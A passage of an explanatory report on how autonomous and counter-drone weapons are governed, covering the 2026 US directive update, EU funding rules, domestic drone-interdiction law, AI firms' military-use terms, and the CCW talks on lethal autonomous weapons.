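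### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review of the directive. No updated text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to American policy.

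The memorandum calls for adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires that systems be reliable and controllable, and that commanders remain accountable. It does not mention the exemptions, so it gives little indication whether the update will widen or tighten them.

CSIS describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 2012 directive already had an expiry date and needed recertification within five years, so the change is the faster pace. Yearly reviews would let officials quickly correct a loose phrase such as "defending", but would also let them remove a safeguard before the public learned whether it had worked.

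Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the deadline a week later. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after such incidents. He added that an enemy could cause an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. This is plausible for air defence, where a false signal that makes a friendly aircraft look hostile might be enough to cause friendly fire. He asked for answers by 26 June to six questions, including how the update would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory.

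Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law. Systems would have to allow for supervision and intervention, include a fail-safe that returns control to a person, and keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. If these rules covered jammers, they would rule out unsupervised ones.

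The proposed repository could be the bill's most useful part for counter-weapon systems, because the public record of their mistakes is mostly accidents too serious to hide. But the bill would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered final passage of the Senate language uncertain.

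### When delay counts as a risk

Exempt systems go through the Pentagon's ordinary approvals, such as weapon-safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies. Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 speeds up those approvals for counter-drone equipment. According to Vincent, it treats delay as an operational risk and has the military's counter-drone task force keep a shared store of hazard assessments and safety measures. It also orders a single approval process for software that has already passed its tests, to cut the wait from months to weeks or days.

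Sharing assessments is sensible because it saves each base from having to work out from how far away a laser can injure a pilot's eyes. But an assessment made for a desert base may not suit a base beside a city, where the same beam or jammer would reach far more people.

Hegseth replaced the memorandum with a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The correction removed the role of a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate reviews before fielding. Military units now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser. The reason for the change is not public. It may be organisational, but the reviews now pass through the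 body whose job is to field the equipment quickly.

Recording delays corrects a bias. An official who refuses a request is seldom blamed when a drone later damages a base, because nobody can be sure the equipment would have stopped it. But Vincent mentions no matching record of approvals that cause harm, and a balanced system would record both kinds of error.

The 2023 directive moves most counter-weapon systems out of senior review and into ordinary approvals, and the 2026 memoranda put pressure on the officials who give those approvals. An update that widened the exemptions would give those officials more systems to approve.

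### European money for defensive systems

The European Union limits which autonomous weapons it will fund, though it has no common rule on which ones its members may build. Regulation 2021/697 set up the European Defence Fund, which has about 8 billion euros for joint research and development from 2021 to 2027. Article 10 bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. It still allows funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

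A weapon loses its funding only if it is lethal and autonomous, leaves no possibility of meaningful human control, and strikes people. An interceptor that attacks only drones does not strike people, so the Fund could pay for it even without the words about countermeasures. Those words mainly remove doubt for developers and officials.

A harder case is a system that automatically shells artillery, which might kill gunners. Its maker could argue either that it strikes guns and not humans or that it is a defensive countermeasure. The regulation does not define "countermeasures" or "defensive purposes". The better reading is that a defensive purpose does not exempt a weapon designed to strike people, because almost any army can describe its weapons as defensive and the ban would otherwise prohibit very little.

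The European Defence Fund's rule depends on who is hit, while the American rule depends mostly on what the system targets and which officials have approved it. If an automatic weapon attacked crewed tanks, the European phrase "strikes against humans" would at least leave room to ask whether the crew counts, but the American term "materiel" does not refer to people. The Fund's rule covers only projects the Fund pays for, however. A member state can pay for the same weapon from its own budget, and the EU's AI Act would not restrict it because the Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

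### Who may disable a drone at home

In the United States, the main legal question is who may interfere with a drone. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a serious crime. Other laws forbid private jamming and restrict intercepting radio communications, and the interception laws can apply even to a system that only monitors the link between a drone and its pilot. A stadium owner who jams a drone could therefore break several laws even if no one is hurt.

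Congress has made exceptions for particular agencies. The military may act against drones that threaten some of its own sites. Since 2018 the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice have had similar powers to protect certain places and events from a credible threat. They may track a drone, warn its pilot, disrupt or take over its controls, seize it, or use reasonable force to destroy it. They must coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when these actions could affect aviation.

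In December 2025, Congress extended these powers to state and local police and prison authorities through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence act. Their officers must first complete federal training and may use only federally approved equipment. Private companies still may not disable drones, even over their own power stations or stadiums.

The argument for the act is that federal teams can't attend every football match or guard every prison, and drones routinely drop drugs into prison yards. One objection is that most drones over an American city belong to hobbyists, photographers or businesses, so police who act on every alarm will mostly disable harmless ones. Another is that if more agencies have jammers, they are more likely to interfere with each other or with aircraft, and even two federal agencies failed to coordinate in Texas.

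Training and approved equipment reduce the danger, but the choice of equipment matters more at home than at a front line. Police can often end a flight by finding the pilot. When they cannot, taking control of the drone and landing it is safer than jamming it, which may drop it on a crowd. The law already allows both methods.

### OpenAI, Anduril and drone defence

AI developers also set limits through the terms of use for their models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned military uses until January 2024, when it replaced that ban with a narrower one on using its models to harm people or develop weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons company, to improve defences against drones. The companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats so that software could combine information quickly, reduce the load on operators and help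 them respond to attacks.

OpenAI presented the work as defensive and consistent with its policies because it aimed to protect soldiers from drones. According to press reports, some employees disagreed in internal discussions and doubted that the company could limit its technology to shooting down drones. One remarked that Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, had also begun as an air-defence system.

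Their more serious objection is that Anduril also makes attack drones and missiles. Software that merges sensor data and ranks threats is useful for offence as well as defence, and a supplier would find it difficult to see how its customer was using it. There is little public evidence that the partnership has led to a system in service, so the employees' concern can't yet be confirmed or dismissed.

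OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon, from early 2026, sets a different kind of limit. The wording OpenAI published bars the military from using the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator to approve each shot, so the limit seems to allow automatic defence against missiles and drones, and perhaps much more. OpenAI has said the agreement refers to the rules in force when it was signed, which would preserve the limit if a new directive were looser.

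### Missile defence in the Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a firmer position. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including labelling the company a supply chain risk.

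According to press accounts of the talks, missile defence was part of the dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile flying towards the United States. Pentagon officials claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that they could call the company and work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the military use its models for missile defence.

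The two sides therefore seem to have disagreed less about missile defence than about who decides what counts as an exception. Michael said publicly that negotiating exceptions one by one was unworkable, because the Pentagon could not predict every situation it would face. That objection is fair if commanders would have to consult the supplier during an attack, but weaker if the exception is agreed in advance. Directive 3000.09 is itself a list of exceptions, and commanders use Patriot without calling the Pentagon.

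Amodei justified the limit by arguing that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The same reasoning applies to some defensive systems. A language model is a poor choice for controlling an interceptor in its last seconds, when a small, specialised program is faster and easier to test. It could be more useful earlier, by summarising reports or suggesting which battery should respond, and an operator could still reject its advice.

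NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, strengthens the government's position in such disputes. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year for essential work.

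The rule makes sense for air defence, because a government would not want a supplier to be able to switch off a city's protection during a raid. But it also removes one of the few technical safeguards against conversion, the seller's control of the software. A company can still refuse a sale or negotiate limits in the contract. After delivery, though, the limits on the system's use depend mainly on the government's own rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress.

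## The international talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive binds no other country. Governments that want shared rules have sought them mainly in Geneva, through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 member states can add protocols on particular weapons, such as the one banning blinding lasers. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

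Counter-weapon systems have always fitted awkwardly into these talks, whose official subject is "lethal autonomous weapon systems". A gun that shoots down missiles by itself is autonomous, but its purpose is to save lives. Whether the rules cover it depends on a few phrases that delegations have changed several times, most recently in September 2026.

### Three provisions in the December 2025 draft

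From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked with a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covered any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in. Delegations had accepted its wording only provisionally, and no part was final until they agreed on the whole text.

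Under one of the provisions that mattered most for systems that attack objects, a system still counted as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its owner could use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment. So a navy could not exempt its Phalanx guns from the rules by promising to fire only at missiles. Another provision allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future but did not name any.

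The remaining provision, in a list of measures for keeping people in control, advised states to confine systems to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". Read literally, this excluded firing at people, who are not objects, but it was only a recommendation because the draft introduced the whole list with "should". The phrase "military objects" is vague. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took it to mean military objectives by nature, such as tanks, but a government could have argued that a civilian lorry in army use also qualified.

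### What the group adopted on 4 September 2026

The group adopted its final report late on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it separately from the drafts of 7 July and 3 September. The chair did not recommend a treaty. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", which the member states could later turn into a binding protocol or a political declaration, or not use at all.

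| Provision in the December 2025 draft | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A system is not excluded because it can be used without loss of life | Survived in a changed form, as paragraph 25(b), under a narrower main definition |
| Certain types of systems may be excluded later | The definition stays open to future understandings under paragraph 25(c), so states can still ask for exclusions |
| Use restricted to military objects | Dropped before the July draft |

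Paragraph 25 now describes a combination of weapons and components that is capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operator's intervention and "in a way that results in loss of life". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the full wording and calls it a mixed success.

The chair's explanation of the definition leaves little room to argue that its words about loss of life exclude systems that attack only objects. In a statement for the record a few hours before the adoption, which the UN has published as an automatic transcript, he said that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement, so the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary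 function but had not adopted them.

This gives uneven results for the systems in earlier sections. Phalanx can kill a boat's crew, so it is covered even when it is guarding against missiles. An interceptor drone that picks its own targets is probably also covered, since its explosive charge can kill. A drone that only throws a net over quadcopters is probably not covered. A jammer that chooses its own targets is hard to classify, because delegations would first have to agree that it is a weapon and then decide whether jamming counts as the cause when a drone crashes and kills someone.

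The chair also explained that the definition covers a system if people only describe the kind of target and the machine decides which objects match. It does not cover a system if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation. An officer who sends interceptors against twenty Shaheds now on the radar has picked out a specific group, while one who tells them to attack any Shahed that appears before dawn has only described a kind of target. The American directive makes almost the same distinction.

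But the American classification depends on the operator's orders, and a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode is still capable of firing by itself. It is therefore less certain that having a crew approve every shot takes the battery outside the Geneva definition. The chair's remark about chosen targets suggests that it does, but his emphasis on capability suggests that it does not.

Sari sees a similar problem with networks. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, meaning those a weapon needs to work. The adopted text covers components "operating together". The chair considered the two phrases equivalent, but Sari doubts it. In a modern air-defence network, one radar may find the target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles change from minute to minute. Read literally, the definition could cover a sensor merely because it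 might send data to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody considers a weapon.

### What else fell out

The group also dropped a safeguard against converting defensive systems. The December draft recommended a legal review whenever a modification significantly affected how a system finds and engages targets or what effects it has. Such a review would have covered an interceptor reprogrammed to attack trucks. At a meeting a week after the group adopted its report, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from it, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications.

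A paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law was deleted on 3 September, the day before the deadline. The December version had let states keep small numbers of such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, which would have mattered to makers of counter-drone systems. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) gives the chair's explanation that some delegations refused the word "shall" because it belongs in a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

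Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) made a similar criticism but accepted the report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had tried to restore the limit on targets before the final session. Its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

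The ban's wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that outlawed those mines. That treaty does not ban mines designed to explode under vehicles, even though vehicles have people in them, and the ICRC's proposals divide autonomous weapons in much the same way. The clause about target profiles seems to block an obvious way round the ban. John Canning's proposal for machines that target weapons would allow a robot programmed to destroy rifles. Its users could claim that it aims at objects, but in practice a rifle held at shoulder height represents a soldier.

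The ICRC's case for the ban is mainly practical, although it also argues that a machine should not decide who dies. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk breaking the law, because the law protects a soldier who is wounded or surrendering and a sensor may not detect the change. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort, and to criminals and armed groups.

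The argument about objects concerns the time between the decision to attack and the strike. A missile or warship remains a military objective as long as it is in working order. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and an autonomous weapon that began searching for it at noon would not detect the change. Suppose that each hour, 5 percent of the civilian lorries an army still has on loan go back to their owners. A weapon that selected one of the original lorries after ten hours would have about a 40 percent chance of choosing one that had returned to civilian use and was therefore protected. The same delay would add almost no such risk if the target were a tank.

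This lowers one risk but leaves others, including misclassification. The Patriot batteries that destroyed friendly aircraft in 2003 were searching for missiles, which are military by nature, and misclassified the aircraft.

### How this differs from an exemption for defence

An exemption for defence depends on why a weapon is used, while the ICRC's proposals depend on what it targets. An automatic gun that shoots anyone who crosses a border could be exempt because its owner can truthfully call it defensive, but the ICRC's proposals would ban it. A missile that searches for enemy radars ahead of an invasion is part of an attack, but the proposals would permit it if its use met the other rules.

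| Target | Under the ICRC's proposals | Under an exemption for defence | Anyone normally inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile in flight | The machine may select it | The machine may select it if it threatens the defender | No |
| Crewed tank | The machine may select it, even when it is parked | The machine may select it only while it is attacking | Yes |
| Civilian-model drone carrying a grenade | An operator would probably have to select it | The machine may select it as it approaches | No |

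Both the ICRC's line and the moral argument for machines that attack only machines would allow automatic fire at a cruise missile, which has no one inside. The moral argument fails when people are inside the target, as in a tank. The ICRC, however, names tanks and warships as military objectives by nature, so its wording would let a machine choose a tank and kill the crew. It would presumably allow automatic fire at a howitzer too. Yet the ICRC's own worry about wounded and surrendering soldiers also applies to these crews. A machine that attacks vehicles may be less likely to miss a surrender, since a crew that climbs out and walks away is no longer in the target, but men trapped in a burning tank cannot get out.

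A quadcopter in a shop is plainly civilian. A lawyer could argue that it becomes military by nature once an army has bought it and fitted it to drop grenades. But an interceptor cannot apply that distinction, because the airframe looks the same on its camera whether it belongs to an army, a journalist or an aid worker surveying a damaged bridge. The safest reading is that the interceptor may not select quadcopters by itself, even though nobody is aboard and a grenade it carries may be about to kill someone.

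That would not leave soldiers defenceless, because an operator could still choose each quadcopter as a target and let the software chase it. Ukrainian interceptors already work this way against Shaheds. For attacks with more quadcopters than the operators could handle, negotiators could allow automatic defence against uncrewed aircraft inside a small area that the defender has closed to other flights, for as long as the attack lasts. Checking whether a defender had met these conditions would be much easier than checking a claim to be acting in defence.

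### Who wants defensive systems left out

Several governments have favoured definitions that leave out today's air defences. In 2016 France said at the talks that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that neither supervised weapons nor existing automatic ones belonged in the category. The Dutch definition of 2017 covered only weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch. In 2018 China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons, including that no one can end their operation once it has started. Russia has argued against putting existing, highly automated systems in a special category that needs urgent limits.

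Phalanx and Patriot would fall outside the French, Dutch and Chinese definitions because a crew supervises them and can switch them off, or because they are already in service. The definitions did not require a weapon to be defensive to be excluded, so an attack drone that an operator could recall would also fall outside the Dutch definition.

Governments that want missile defence left out worry about reputation as well as the lack of time to react. India warned in September against stigmatising new technologies, and few navies would want critics to call the gun that protects their sailors a lethal autonomous weapon.

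In September the group rejected proposals to define systems by purpose or primary function, which would have offered a way to exclude missile defence. The chair did not name the sponsors. On the same day, Türkiye made a narrower request, putting on record its understanding that the report allows autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". It also stated that paragraph 25 is descriptive and leaves future understandings open. Italy called the definition broad enough to refine during negotiations. The United States praised it as flexible and clear, although the definition covers the American systems that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review.

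Campaigners reply that manufacturers and armies could exploit a broad exclusion for defence by calling almost any weapon defensive. Russia's use of S-300 air-defence missiles against Zaporizhzhia supports their argument. People chose that target, so the attack was not autonomous, but it shows that a system labelled defensive can still be used to attack. The chair's focus on capability partly addresses this problem, because relabelling a weapon does not change what it can do.

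Campaigners also point out that the rules can cover a weapon without banning it. Article 36 and the Stop Killer Robots coalition want a wide definition, with bans for some systems and limits for the rest. A navy using Phalanx would have to test it, train its crew, restrict where and when it fires by itself, and keep someone responsible for it. Responsible navies already do most of this, so their reluctance makes more sense as a worry that later negotiators could add stricter rules for any system inside the definition.

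A narrow exclusion might satisfy both sides. It could cover systems that operate from a fixed site or a crewed vehicle, can engage only uncrewed munitions in flight, and can be stopped by a person while they operate. Phalanx can also fire at boats and Patriot can destroy aircraft, so neither would qualify unless its makers disabled that function and let inspectors check. Most defences do more than one job, so an exclusion tight enough to prevent relabelling would cover few of them.

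### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference, planned for 16 to 20 November, was to make the next decision. In September the group had recommended that the conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The delegations were far apart at the preparatory meeting a week later.

| Delegation | What it wanted next | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
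| Austria | A mandate to negotiate a protocol | More discussion would settle nothing that the group had left open |
| South Africa | A clear negotiating mandate, inside the CCW | Separate forums would deepen divisions |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly with political commitments added | Repeating the old mandate would not match the urgency |
| France | A new mandate, which could be for negotiations | Experts still had gaps to fill, and views differed |
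| United States | Several years of work, more sessions and expert subgroups | Legal and technical questions needed more detail |
| India | Further deliberation and exchanges on national practice | Technology was changing fast, and states face different security conditions |
| Russia | A group that remains a forum for discussion | Existing law is enough, and it saw no convincing case for new limits |

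Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days a year if the group was only going to repeat itself.

Support for a treaty was broad, but the conference needed agreement from all 128 members. Before the last expert session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Midway through the conference, the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a larger figure, which counted support for a treaty rather than readiness to negotiate from that text.

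The talks broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after a night of negotiation. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, attributes the failure to Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had led the push for a binding treaty within one year.

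Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Instead, the conference extended the work by two years and told states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. This wording goes slightly further than the old, under which the group could only formulate elements of an instrument. The group is now supposed to write the instrument itself, but its legal force is undecided and it may turn out to be a non-binding declaration.

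The outcome is closest to what the United States had asked for in September, a longer mandate with time for detailed legal work. Russia avoided a commitment to a treaty. The states that wanted one can argue for it again in two years, with a text to work from, but they will still face a veto. The Guardian noted that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its most recent protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing up unexploded munitions after a war.

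The mandate puts every air-defence question left open in September back up for discussion. Delegations can again ask to exclude missile defence, and the ICRC can again ask to limit targets to military objectives by nature. Until delegations settle these questions, a government that buys an autonomous interceptor must follow IHL and its own national rules, but the adopted elements do not bind it.

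Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, after the CCW, which works by consensus, had produced too little. Such a treaty could be stricter, but Russia and the United States, which build many of the systems in question, probably wouldn't join. India and South Korea have also warned against splitting the work between forums.

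The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, twelve days after the conference ended, renewed its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Negotiators would not need to define a defensive system, because the ban would not cover weapons that can select only missiles and drones. The ban would remove states' best reason to demand an exemption for missile defence, but it would not satisfy Russia, which rejects any new prohibition.
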